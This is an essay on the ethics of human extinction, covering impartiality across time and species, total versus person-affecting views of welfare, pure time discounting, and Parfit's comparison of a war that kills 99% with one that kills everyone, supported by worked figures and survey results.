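# Human extinction, the loss of all intelligent life, and the impartial value of the far future

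## What it means to judge the far future impartially

Human extinction is the end of the biological species *Homo sapiens*. Philosophers have treated its ethics as a field of study for only about twenty years. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, calls the field existential ethics and traces its late start to two old beliefs that made extinction seem impossible, which gave people little reason to ask how bad it would be. One was the Great Chain of Being, the belief that creation is eternally complete and no kind of creature could ever disappear from it, which lasted until Georges Cuvier and other naturalists discredited it in the early 1800s. The other was the Christian belief that the world would end in eternal life for believers, so humanity could not simply vanish.

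Nearly everyone who considers the question now agrees that a catastrophe killing all of humanity would be very bad. They disagree about why, which becomes clearer when we compare two cases. In the first, a catastrophe kills every human being, but millions of years later another intelligent species evolves and flourishes on Earth for a billion years. In the second, a catastrophe kills every human being in exactly the same way but also leaves the planet permanently sterile. Is the first catastrophe less bad than the second, and if so, for whom?

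Suppose one catastrophe kills every human but spares some animals, and another intelligent species later evolves and enjoys a billion years of good lives, while a second catastrophe sterilizes the planet. The human victims lose just as much in both. The first is less bad for the surviving animals, though they are probably not why most people would judge it less bad. The members of the later species would not have missed out if the planet had been sterilized, because they would never have existed. People who still find the first catastrophe much less bad seem to think that those good lives improve the outcome even if nobody would have been worse off without them, while people who find the two about equally bad may think that what matters most about our extinction is that it is ours. Neither reaction is silly, and explaining how they differ requires some care about impartiality.

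### The point of view of the universe

To describe someone as impartial, we must specify toward whom and in what respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002, last revised in September 2026) uses the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition, on which an agent is impartial toward a group in a certain respect if what the agent does in that respect doesn't depend on which members of the group gain or lose. For example, a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee can be impartial among her children in caring for them, and impartial among the candidates in judging their merit, while favouring her own children over everyone else's.

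The best-known attempt to extend impartiality to everyone at once comes from Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, counting everybody it affects. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) starts from a single life. A person's good on the whole consists of the good in all the moments of that life, and the mere fact that one moment comes before another is no reason to care about it more. There can be other reasons to weigh moments differently, since later goods are often less certain, and a week ten years from now may matter more than this week if the person will by then be better able to enjoy it. Sidgwick then applies the same reasoning to different people's lives. Universal good consists of the goods of all individuals, and no individual's good is more important than any other's "from the point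 of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". The phrase stands for a judgement of value that does not depend on who is making it.

An impartial judge may still treat people differently. Sidgwick allows for cases in which more good is likely to come about in one life than in another, and the eighteenth-century philosopher William Godwin had already drawn a notorious conclusion from a similar idea. If a fire trapped both Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings would improve thousands of readers, and a chambermaid, Godwin would save the archbishop, even if the chambermaid were Godwin's own mother. "What magic is there," he asked, in the pronoun "my"? One can reject Godwin's conclusion and still see his point that a person's relation to the judge adds nothing to the value of that person's life.

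People can be partial between times and between species, as well as between persons. Sidgwick holds that, from a universal point of view, the date at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. He concludes that posterity should concern a utilitarian as much as the living do, except that we are less certain how, or whether, our actions will affect it. He also finds it "arbitrary and unreasonable" to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being. He admits that comparing human pleasures with those of animals is even harder than comparing one human's with another's, but replies that anyone who thinks animal pain matters at all faces the same difficulty.

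Sidgwick accepts impartiality along all three dimensions, but a person can accept it along some and reject it along others. A government economist might count all living people equally, whatever their nationality, but discount welfare in the year 2500 simply because it comes later. An animal advocate might give a pig's pain the same weight as a human's but think little about creatures not yet alive. Many people would probably say that a human life matters as much in one century as in another, but more than an equally good life of some other kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes T. M. Scanlon's defence of a similar view, that being "of human born" is a strong reason to give a being the same status as other humans. Critics call such views speciesism, by analogy with racism. Scanlon denies that they rest on prejudice, because he thinks the reason comes from our relation to other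 humans and does not require us to think them superior.

When comparing the two catastrophes, only someone impartial about both time and species will count the later species' billion years at full weight. Most people profess a different kind of impartiality, equal concern for all humans now alive, which does not bear on this comparison.

### Outcomes, duties and attachments

Even complete impartiality about how good an outcome would be does not settle what we ought to do about it or what we may care about. These are three separate questions, and discussions of extinction often shift between them without notice.

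Sidgwick thought that, impartially considered, nobody's good is more important than anybody else's, and that reason therefore requires each of us to aim at good generally and not just at some part of it. Thomas Nagel, in a reply quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, grants the claim about importance but doubts that it should govern everything we do. He points out that each of us also has a life of our own to lead, and that this fact may be just as basic to practical reason. Paul Hurley similarly thinks that impersonal equal concern is the right tool for ranking states of affairs, but that judging actions calls for an interpersonal kind of concern, under which each person has claims against interference by others. On Hurley's view, it can be wrong to bring about a better outcome. One could believe, for example, that a planet of very happy non-humans would be a better outcome than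 a planet of moderately happy humans, and also that nobody may kill a single human to bring it about. These beliefs conflict only if one assumes that the right act is always the one with the best result.

Whom we may care about more is a separate question from whose life is more valuable. A parent who regarded their own child as merely one among millions would strike most of us as monstrous, even if we are sure that every child's life is equally valuable. The parent has a *partial reason*, a reason to favour someone because of one's own relation to them. Philosophers disagree about where such reasons come from. Sidgwick thought that each of us should in practice look after a limited number of people, roughly in proportion to their closeness to us, because this best serves the universal good. Others, including Samuel Scheffler, hold that valuing a relationship for its own sake already involves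 seeing reasons to favour the people in it, and that these reasons need no further justification in terms of the general good. Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, argued that Sidgwick's standpoint separates the theory's justification from the dispositions that make people who they are.

So a person might judge the first catastrophe to be far better than the second and still take no comfort in it. Someone whose sister has died can likewise accept that a stranger's recovery is just as good as hers would have been, and still grieve. Nor is strong grief at the thought of humanity's end in itself evidence that the outcome is worse, impartially considered, than one in which other beings flourish.

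### Counting people who might never exist

Impartiality means giving everyone's welfare equal weight, but this does not settle how to count people who exist in one outcome and not in another, and there are two opposite views on this.

On the *total view*, an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare in all the lives it contains. On the *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Imagine a community of ten people. If they have no children, each of them has a life with welfare 8, where 0 marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. If they make some sacrifices and raise twenty children, each of the ten has welfare 7 and each child has welfare 6. The sums are:

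- no children: 10 × 8 = 80
- twenty children: (10 × 7) + (20 × 6) = 190

The total view ranks the outcome with children higher, by 110. On the person-affecting view, the childless outcome cannot be worse, because it is worse for no one. Without the children, the original ten would each be better off by 1, and the twenty would not be worse off, because they would never exist.

Sidgwick was already using the total view when he wrote that, on utilitarian principles, population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest. He contrasted this with maximizing average happiness, an aim he said economists of Malthus's school often took for granted. In the example, the average is 8 without the children and about 6.3 with them, so those economists would also prefer the childless outcome, though for a different reason.

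Each view has consequences that trouble its own supporters. The arithmetic that favours the twenty children also ranks a hundred people at welfare 1 above ten people at welfare 8. By the same arithmetic, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than ten billion people with excellent lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. Person-affecting principles also have troubling consequences when a whole generation chooses to be the last. Softer versions of these principles give the extra people some weight, but less than people who will exist anyway.

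Someone can hold the person-affecting view while giving equal weight to everyone who ever lives, in any country, century or species. Its supporters deny that failing to come into existence is a loss to anybody. Two people can therefore both be impartial in Sidgwick's sense and still disagree about the two catastrophes. On the total view, the first is less bad by the total welfare of the later species, which over a billion years could far exceed all the welfare humans have ever enjoyed. On the person-affecting view, that later welfare makes no difference to how bad our extinction is, and the second catastrophe is worse only because of the animals that die in it. If the other intelligent beings were already alive when disaster struck, the catastrophe that left the planet sterile would kill them, and both views would count their deaths against it.

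The total view does not guarantee that extinction is bad either, because it adds up welfare, and welfare can be negative. Sidgwick assumed that human life on average contains more pleasure than pain, and defended this by pointing out that most people, in most conditions, act as if death were among the worst of evils. He acknowledged that thoughtful people had denied the assumption. If they were right and things never improved, a longer future would make the total smaller.

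### Going extinct and being extinct

Two people could agree that human extinction in a pandemic would be bad, but for different reasons. One might think only of the suffering and shortened lives of the roughly 8 billion people now alive. The other might also think of all the people who would never live. Torres cites a calculation by the astronomer Carl Sagan that 500 trillion more people would live if humanity lasted another 10 million years, which is over sixty thousand for each person alive today.

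Torres distinguishes *Going Extinct*, the process by which a species ends, from *Being Extinct*, the lasting state in which it no longer exists. The difference resembles that between dying and being dead. A person can dread the pain of dying with or without dreading the state that follows. With extinction, the distinction matters most at the end, when the last person dies. Everyone can agree that a disaster gets worse as it kills more people, but they may disagree about how much worse it gets when no one is left. Parfit thought that the step from 99% dead to 100% is much worse than the step from peace to 99%.

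Torres sorts the possible answers into three families. On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only because Going Extinct is bad, so the badness levels off when nobody is left to harm. On *further-loss views*, Being Extinct is also bad, so the badness rises again at that point, by a little or by an enormous amount depending on how much one thinks has been lost. On *pro-extinctionist views*, Being Extinct is better than carrying on, because of the suffering in human life or the damage humans do to the rest of nature. Most pro-extinctionists still firmly oppose killing anyone, and some would call an empty world better than ours without calling it good.

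The clearest test is an extinction with no pain and no early deaths, in which everyone freely decides not to have children and the last people die old and content.

- On an equivalence view, nothing about this extinction is bad.
- On a further-loss view, it is still bad, and possibly a tragedy on a colossal scale.
- On a pro-extinctionist view, it leaves the world better than if humanity had continued.

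"Painless" has to mean more than the absence of pain here. If everyone died instantly and without warning, nobody would suffer, but billions of lives would be cut short. An equivalence theorist who believes that death harms the person who dies would call that very bad, but one who agrees with Epicurus that death is nothing to us, because we no longer exist once we are dead, may have no objection.

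These families only partly match the views about welfare. People with person-affecting views tend toward equivalence, and the total view implies a further loss if future lives would be good enough. But further-loss views are a much broader group. Some of their defenders care less about the number of happy people than about the art and science that would disappear, or about projects that earlier generations began and nobody would finish. A later species could make up for only some of these losses. It could supply the missing welfare, perhaps many times over, and it could do its own science and might even rediscover most of ours. But it could not carry on our languages or our families, and it is far from obvious that it could finish what we started.

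Philosophers writing about extinction also use "humanity" in many different ways and have not agreed on what it means, as Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’*. Torres points out that some futurists extend it to any successors we might have, including non-biological ones, and some add that the successors must have a moral status comparable to ours. On that usage, *Homo sapiens* could disappear forever without "human extinction" taking place, and two people who both say they oppose human extinction could want opposite things. In the biological sense, both of the catastrophes described at the start are human extinctions, even though other beings flourish for a billion years in one of them.

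## A death today and a death in five hundred years

Someone might judge the two catastrophes about equally bad simply because the later species lives so far in the future. This is *pure time preference*, the economists' term for counting welfare for less only because it comes later. We have many other reasons to give less weight to the distant future, such as how little we know about it, and much of the dispute over discounting is about whether any reason to discount remains once we set those aside.

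Consider two people whose lives are alike except for their dates. One dies in an accident today, and the other dies in the same kind of accident 500 years from now. A person with a pure time preference of 1% a year counts next year's welfare as 1/1.01 of the same welfare this year, the following year's as 1/1.01², and so on. For that person, the number of future deaths that count as much as one death today is

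(1 + rate)^years

At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today counts as much as 1.01^500, or about 145, deaths in five hundred years. At 5%, it counts as much as about 39 billion, nearly five times the number of people now alive. An official in 1526 who discounted at 5% should therefore have preferred the deaths of everyone alive in 2026 to the death of one contemporary.

| Pure time preference per year | Deaths in 500 years that count as one death today | Value of an endless future with constant yearly welfare, in years of present welfare |
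|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 145 | 100 |
| 1.5% | 1,710 | 67 |
| 5% | 39 billion | 20 |

Economists use rates in this range. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, describes a dispute over climate policy between William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern. Nordhaus set the rate at 1.5%. Stern thought pure time preference indefensible and used 0.1%, only to allow for the yearly chance of human extinction. Their different views on discounting largely explain why they disagreed about how fast to cut emissions. Discounting has a large effect even within a lifetime. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) point out in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* that at 2%, a life that starts 35 years from now counts for about half as much as an identical life that starts today.

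### How discounting shrinks the loss from extinction

Suppose that humans, or whoever follows them, would enjoy the same amount of welfare, W, every year for ever. At a discount rate r, the whole future is worth W/(1 + r) + W/(1 + r)² + …, which equals W/r. At 1%, an endless future is worth only 100 years of present welfare. The first 500 years account for more than 99 of those 100, and everything afterwards is worth about eight months. At this rate, losing a billion years of welfare starting in 2526 would be less bad than losing the coming year's.

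If each person now alive would otherwise have had another 40 years, a billion-year future with a constant population contains 25 million times as much welfare as those 40 years. At a 1% annual discount rate, the 40 years are worth about 33 years of present welfare and the entire future about 100, so Torres's further loss, the loss of all later generations, is only about twice the loss to the living.

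Discounting shrinks the value of the later species' welfare even more. If the species appears a million years after us, someone who discounts at 1% a year must divide its welfare by a number more than 4,300 digits long, and no plausible amount of happiness over a billion years would make up for that. This person could accept the total view, care equally about all species, and still find the two catastrophes equally bad. Probably few people who find them equally bad would recognize discounting as their reason.

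### Reasons that only roughly follow time

The best-known attack on discounting welfare comes from Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*. He later returned to the subject with the economist Tyler Cowen in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). A social discount rate is the yearly rate at which a government or other planner marks down future benefits and losses. Parfit had no objection to one that merely corrects sums of money for inflation. He objected to applying one to the losses themselves, as some people had seriously proposed for deaths from nuclear waste. At 5%, he wrote, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years, a conclusion he called outrageous. (The ratio is actually a little under 300 million, and reaching a billion takes about 425 years, but the conclusion is no less outrageous for that.)

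Parfit accepts many of the reasons people give for discounting, but shows that they are not about time. The most obvious is uncertainty. If radiation escapes in 400 years, people may by then have a cure, and a very optimistic person might think deaths from it a billion times less likely than deaths from a leak next year. That would justify worrying a billion times less, but only because the deaths probably won't happen. If they do happen, each is as bad as a death now. Predictions also don't become less reliable at a steady yearly rate, and some become more reliable. "Everyone alive in 2026 has died" will almost certainly be false next year and true in 2226. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a positive discount rate as an allowance for the probability of outcomes that an economic model leaves out, but this is a reason to discount for risk, not for lateness.

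Growing wealth is another reason that people often mix up with time. Economists usually break down the discount rate on future *goods* with a formula that goes back to the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, Arrow (1995) tentatively put δ at 1%, η at 1.5 and g at between 1.2% and 2%, for a discount rate of roughly 3% to 4%. Most of that rate reflects the expectation that future people will be richer than us and so gain less from an extra dollar. If climate change made them poorer instead, g would be negative, and an extra dollar could be worth more to them than to us. This reasoning applies only to extra consumption,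 so it doesn't make a rich person's pain or death matter less than a poor person's.

Opportunity costs are harder to separate out. Money set aside now can earn a return, and if the return is high enough, compensating someone in twenty years might cost us only a tenth of what it would cost next year. Parfit's example is a policy that causes genetic deformities. If we will pay the compensation, later deformities cost us less. But if we won't, because nobody could tell which deformities the policy had caused, the return on our investments has no bearing on how bad the later ones are. Extinction is like the second case, because it would leave nobody to compensate.

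Some writers appeal to democracy instead, arguing that if most voters care less about the distant future, their government should too. Parfit replies that this confuses whether a government may overrule its voters with whether the voters are right. A majority might also want an aggressive war and not care about the foreigners it would kill.

He also compares distance in time with distance in space. Our families, clients and fellow citizens mostly live nearer to us than strangers do, so physical distance is also a rough guide to many things that matter morally. Yet nobody proposes to discount deaths at some percentage per yard.

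### The chance that no one will be alive

The uncertainties Sidgwick allowed for included whether later people would exist at all. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, it has about a 61% chance of lasting 500 years. There is therefore only about a 61% chance that anyone will be alive in 2526 to benefit from a measure that would save one life that year.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares the risk of extinction with the ordinary risk of death. Let M be the yearly chance of human extinction and m the yearly chance that a given person dies of something else. A purely selfish person multiplies the value of consumption by (1 − M)(1 − m) for each year of delay, because either event would prevent them from enjoying it. If people care about their descendants' welfare as much as their own and births exactly replace deaths, the yearly factor is just 1 − M.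 An individual death then doesn't change the total value, because someone else is there to enjoy the consumption, but extinction leaves no one to enjoy it.

This kind of discounting is compatible with impartiality. Chichilnisky and colleagues imagine a judge who might turn out to be any person who ever lives, with an equal chance of being each of them, provided that the person's generation comes into existence. The judge gives later people less weight only because they are less likely to exist, and counts their welfare in full if they do.

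A 1% yearly extinction risk and a 1% pure time preference reduce the value of the future by similar amounts, but they have very different implications for preventing extinction. With a constant yearly risk of 0.1% and no pure time preference, the expected future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare, and permanently halving the risk doubles this to 2,000. With a 1% pure time preference, the same reduction in risk raises the value of the future from about 92 years to about 96, a gain of about four years instead of 1,000.

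Growiec and Prettner argue that when people come to believe extinction is more likely, they discount the future more heavily and so have less incentive to invest in preventing extinction. A simple example shows how this could happen. Averting a one-off 1% chance of extinction today adds ten expected years if the background risk afterwards is 0.1% a year, but only one if the background risk is 1%. Prevention is worth less if the world will probably end soon anyway. They allow one exception, when people believe that an intervention will lower the background risk, since that belief would also make them more patient. The exception seems to cover a lot, because many proposed measures are meant to lower that risk. Even where the paradox holds, the future loses expected value because it may never arrive, and this gives no reason to think that the people in it matter less.

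### How much the present must give up

Kenneth Arrow begins his defence of a positive rate with an example from the economist Tjalling Koopmans. Only the present generation can invest, and every unit it gives up yields a small benefit to each later generation for ever. If all generations count equally, the total benefit has no limit, so however much of its income the present generation has already given up, it ought to give up more. Koopmans also proved that, given an endless series of generations and some technical assumptions, no consistent ranking of outcomes can be sensitive to every generation's welfare without favouring earlier ones. Arrow called this a "crushing answer" to those who wanted equal treatment. Chichilnisky and colleagues reply that if humanity is certain to die out eventually, and the risk outpaces population growth, the expected number of people is finite and Koopmans's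 problem does not arise.

Arrow's more practical worry applies even when every generation can invest at the same constant return. Ramsey had shown, in a simple model of this case, that treating everyone equally means saving a fraction 1/η of income, whatever the return is. Arrow cited estimates that put η at 1.5 or less, which implies saving at least two thirds of income. He called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation" and concluded that pure time preference must be positive.

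The figure depends heavily on η. With η = 3, the required saving falls to a third. But even if the sacrifice really would be that large, Parfit thinks nothing follows about the value of later welfare. If we believe that no generation has to make more than a certain sacrifice for later ones, he argues, we should adopt that as a limit on our duties. Discounting is a bad substitute for such a limit, as he shows with a case in which we can prevent either a minor catastrophe in the nearer future or a major one in the further future. Anyone who discounts steeply enough will prevent the minor one, even though preventing the major one would require the same sacrifice.

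Arrow's explanation is closer to Parfit's than his conclusion suggests. In the last part of his lecture, he says that morality requires us to treat all generations alike, but that we need not comply completely because we also have obligations to ourselves. Each generation then gives its own welfare more weight than that of later generations, but gives all very distant generations equal weight. A death in 500 years therefore counts as much as a death in 5,000, whereas under a constant discount rate the later death would count for less. Arrow still arrives at a constant rate because every generation in turn favours itself. Together, their separate saving decisions look as if someone had discounted the whole future at a constant rate, even though no one in the model does so.

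### Nearer generations as kin

Most of us believe that we may do more for our own children than for strangers, and perhaps a little more for our children than for our grandchildren. The next generation contains our children, and each later generation is more distantly related to us. Mogensen uses the term *discounting for kinship* for the view that we may therefore give later generations less weight. Stern, who opposes pure time preference, described this as the only ethical argument for it that had some force.

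The usual objection to time preference is that a person's date of birth is no reason to give them a lower moral status. Mogensen replies that being partial to some people doesn't require giving others a lower status. He cares most about his wife, but he doesn't think her moral status is higher than anyone else's.

Parfit had considered discounting for kinship and found two limits to it. He thought it should not apply to grave harms. For example, a government that expected fallout from its nuclear tests to kill several people should not move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the dead would be foreigners. He also thought the discount must level off, since we owe something even to strangers, and our remote descendants cannot matter less to us than strangers do.

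Mogensen rejects the limit on harms. It may be permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but the reasons against doing so are surely much stronger if the one is your own child. This seems right, although a parent's reluctance to kill their own child doesn't justify killing other people's children. Mogensen accepts that the discount must level off. A constant discount of 1.5% a year would make one person now count as much as 1,710 descendants 500 years from now. That would be acceptable only if we could also favour one of our own over 1,710 living strangers, which he thinks would take excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that the weight we give later people should probably never fall below about 1/500.

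If the weight on future welfare never falls below 1/500 of the weight on present welfare, a billion years of constant welfare count for at least as much as two million years of present welfare. At a constant discount rate of 1% a year, they count for only about a hundred years. Kinship can therefore justify favouring our grandchildren without making the far future negligible. Mogensen accepts that appealing to kinship does not remove the worry about excessive sacrifice.

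A Norwegian family with no relatives in Bangladesh is equally unrelated to Bangladeshis alive now and Bangladeshis in 2526, so kinship gives the family no reason to prefer the earlier ones. Mogensen answers this difficulty by asking what the world's present population has reason to do together. Suppose two mothers can rescue any two of three drowning people: the first mother's son, the second mother's daughter, and a stranger to both. Neither mother has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save the two children. Similarly, the next generation will be the children of the present generation as a whole, and all later humans will be its more distant descendants. Mogensen leaves open who exactly belongs to the present group and how its reasons bear on its members. This answer also doesn't permit a steeper discount. We could have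 had living strangers, such as humans on another planet, and whether we have any shouldn't change how much our descendants count.

### Less valuable, or less of a claim on us?

Anyone who claims that later welfare has less value must specify the date from which they are counting. They could choose a fixed date, but at a discount rate of 1% a year from 1526, a person alive in that year mattered as much as 145 of us, which hardly anyone believes. Or each generation could count from its own present, as people who discount do in practice. A life in 2526 would then be worth 1/145 of a life to us and a whole life to the people of 2526. An assessment that depends on when the assessor lives is not impartial in Sidgwick's sense, though it might still express a reasonable partiality.

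Some defenders of time preference accept this. *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* (2024) argues that our moral *concern* for later welfare should diminish, partly because of our special duties and partly because we can affect events in only one direction in time, both of which are facts about our position as agents.

Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, goes further than Mogensen and argues that nearness in time itself strengthens some duties, regardless of kinship. In his example, a person trapped in a bunker with two missiles can disarm only one. The smaller missile will kill a town's 5,000 inhabitants in five days, and the larger will kill another town's 6,000 inhabitants in seventy years. Lloyd reports that many of the people he has asked would disarm the smaller one. This preference requires a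 discount rate of much less than 1% a year, since a 1% rate would favour the nearer town even if the other had almost 10,000 inhabitants.

These people need not think that the later deaths are less bad. In a 2003 survey by the psychologist Shane Frederick, which Lloyd discusses, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution next year and one in a hundred years were "equally bad". Yet when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in a hundred years to be as good a choice as saving 100 lives this year, the median answer was 324, equivalent to a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. The questions may have encouraged discounting, as Frederick warned, and some respondents may have doubted that the later lives would be saved. But the answers are consistent if "bad" describes an outcome and the choice between programmes reflects what we owe to people. Lloyd relies on this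 distinction, and he too thinks that any plausible discount must level off above zero. The person in the bunker can disarm the smaller missile because she owes more to the people it threatens now, and still believe that the outcome is worse because a thousand more people die.

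## Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% with one that kills everyone

If a death in five hundred years is as bad as a death today, most of what extinction would destroy may lie far in the future. Parfit drew this conclusion at the very end of *Reasons and Persons*, which he finished during the Cold War. There Parfit asks his readers to consider three ways things could go:

1. The world stays at peace.
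2. Nuclear war breaks out, and 99% of all people die.
3. Nuclear war breaks out, and everyone dies.

Each outcome is worse than the one before it, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between the 99% war and the 100% war is "very much greater".

Parfit's claim would plainly be wrong if only deaths counted. Of the roughly eight billion people now alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and the 100% war would kill only another 80 million. Someone with an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only because of what happens to the people who go through it, can reject his claim on these numbers alone. The claim depends on the future that the 80 million survivors would make possible.

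### The argument

Parfit makes his case in a few sentences. With the steps he leaves unstated filled in, it goes like this:

1. Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years.
2. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, so if humanity survives, nearly all of its history may still be to come.
3. After the 99% war, the survivors and their descendants could still have most of that history. After the 100% war, nobody could.
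4. That history would contain a vast amount of value.
5. Losing this value makes an outcome worse, however late the value would have come and even if nobody is left to miss it.
6. So the difference between the two wars includes nearly everything of value in the human future, and the difference between peace and the 99% war does not.

The first step in Parfit's argument, that Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, is fairly secure. Scientific American's *The Survival of Humanity* gives about 1 to 1.5 billion years before the expanding Sun makes Earth uninhabitable for humans. Parfit compares civilization's possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed. If the day represents a billion years and civilization is ten thousand years old, about 0.86 seconds have passed.

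The fifth step is the most controversial among philosophers. Anyone who holds a person-affecting view or discounts future welfare at even 1% a year will reject it.

The fourth step assumes that the future would be good on balance but leaves open what would make it good. Parfit points out that two very different groups could accept his conclusion. Classical utilitarians would point to the enormous sum of happiness that would never exist. Parfit cites Sidgwick, who thought that destroying humanity would be far worse than any other conceivable crime. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about what Sidgwick called "ideal goods", which Parfit lists as the sciences, the arts and moral progress. For them, extinction would be terrible because the highest achievements of these kinds are still to come. Parfit thought that progress might be greatest in non-religious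 ethics because it was the least advanced of these subjects. By his reckoning, many people had studied it systematically only since about 1960.

The utilitarian argument depends on a long future, because half as many years would mean about half as much happiness. For people who care about the highest achievements, humanity has to last only long enough to reach them. If the best science and the most just society would arrive within ten thousand years, the rest of the billion years might add rather little on their view. They can therefore accept Parfit's conclusion even if they expect humanity to last for only a small part of the time available.

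### Counting the lives

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom put a number on the utilitarians' loss, using assumptions that he considered conservative. Suppose that Earth supports a billion people at a time, an eighth of today's population, for the next billion years, and that each of them lives for about a century:

- 10^9 people × 10^9 years = 10^18 years of life
- 10^18 years ÷ 100 years per life = 10^16 lives

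This is ten million billion people. Bostrom left out space settlement and digital minds, either of which could make the number far larger. Even without them, there would be 125 million future lives for each of the 80 million deaths that separate the two wars, and more than a million for each of the 7.92 billion deaths in the 99% war. If failing to create a good life is about as bad as cutting one short, the difference between the two wars is even greater than Parfit's "very much greater" suggests.

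Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) objects that this makes an enormous achievement sound small. All the future lives Bostrom counts will be lived only if humanity survives ten million centuries in a row. Even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving that long requires the risk of extinction to average less than about two in a million per century. Several estimates by people who study these risks put the risk for this century alone at 15% to 20%.

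If humanity faces the same extinction risk, r, in every century, and a billion people live in each century it survives, the expected number of future lives is about 10^9 × (1 − r)/r. The first column of numbers below gives Thorstad's results, and the other two compare them with the deaths in Parfit's wars.

| Extinction risk per century | Expected future lives | Future lives per death among the last 1% | Future lives per death in the 99% war |
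|---|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 10^16 | 125 million | 1.26 million |
| 0.1% | 10^12 | 12,500 | 126 |
| 1% | 10^11 | 1,250 | 13 |
| 20% | 4 × 10^9 | 50 | 0.5 |

At 20%, the expected future contains only about half as many lives as the 99% war would cut short. The ratio is higher in years of life, because the war's victims would already have lived part of their lives. A steady population of ten billion would raise the expected number of future lives to 40 billion, about five for each death in the 99% war. That favours Parfit, but hardly by enough to justify "very much greater".

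Parfit, however, did not expect the risk to stay the same. He wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that we live "during the hinge of history", and that if we act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity becomes almost perfectly safe and lasts the full billion years contributes 10^13 expected lives. Thorstad's figures therefore show that we can't simply multiply a billion people by a billion years, but they refute Parfit only if we can be extremely confident that the danger will never pass.

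### Whether the survivors would recover

The third step of the argument deserves more attention than Parfit gave it. Eighty million survivors would be enough to repopulate the world quickly on a timescale of a billion years. If their numbers grew by 1% a year, they would reach a billion in about 250 years. But a nuclear war that killed 99% of humanity would also destroy much of what the survivors needed to live, and they might die out or never rebuild.

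Let V be the value of a long future, q the chance that humanity has one if there is peace, and p the chance that it has one after the 99% war. The two differences are then:

- between peace and the 99% war: (q − p) × V, plus 7.92 billion deaths
- between the 99% war and the 100% war: p × V, plus 80 million deaths

If V is anywhere near 10^16 lives, the deaths hardly affect the comparison, and Parfit is right only if p is more than half of q. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of a long future if there is peace. If the 99% war reduces this to 40%, the difference between the two wars is four times the difference between peace and the 99% war. If it reduces the chance to 20%, the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater, and a utilitarian should agree with the majority. The ratio of more than a million to one holds only if the war does practically no lasting damage to humanity's prospects.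 Even a fall from 50% to 49% reduces the ratio to 49 to one.

The size of the recovered population matters too. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which births settle at 1.66 per woman, too few to replace the parents. In that case, only another 20 to 30 billion people would ever live, even without a catastrophe. If the survivors of the 99% war had equally small families, they would have about 1% as many descendants, or 200 to 300 million. The difference between peace and the 99% war would then be 99 times as great as the difference between the 99% war and the war that kills everyone, just as it is when we count only deaths. Survivors of a nuclear war might well have larger families than people in rich countries do today. Parfit's argument works only if they do, because it assumes that the number of people in the distant future doesn't depend on how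 many survive the war.

### How other people rank the two differences

Parfit gave no evidence for his guess about what most people believe. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested it on 1,251 British adults recruited online. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and the death of everyone last then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. In the plain version of the question, 213 of 257 participants gave this ranking, and only 50 of the 213, or 23%, agreed with Parfit that the second difference was greater.

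Other participants saw one of four altered versions. In one, the catastrophes killed zebras instead of people. In another, they left people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and a note that humanity could recover if some people survived. The last described a future "better than today in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach unless everyone died. The researchers then repeated the study with 855 American adults, and two of the versions with 196 Oxford students.

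| Version | British adults who agreed with Parfit | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The pattern held up well, except that the infertility version had a weaker effect in the American sample, just short of statistical significance. The team also questioned 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who answered the plain version and gave the expected ranking, 24 agreed with Parfit. There appear to be no independent replications.

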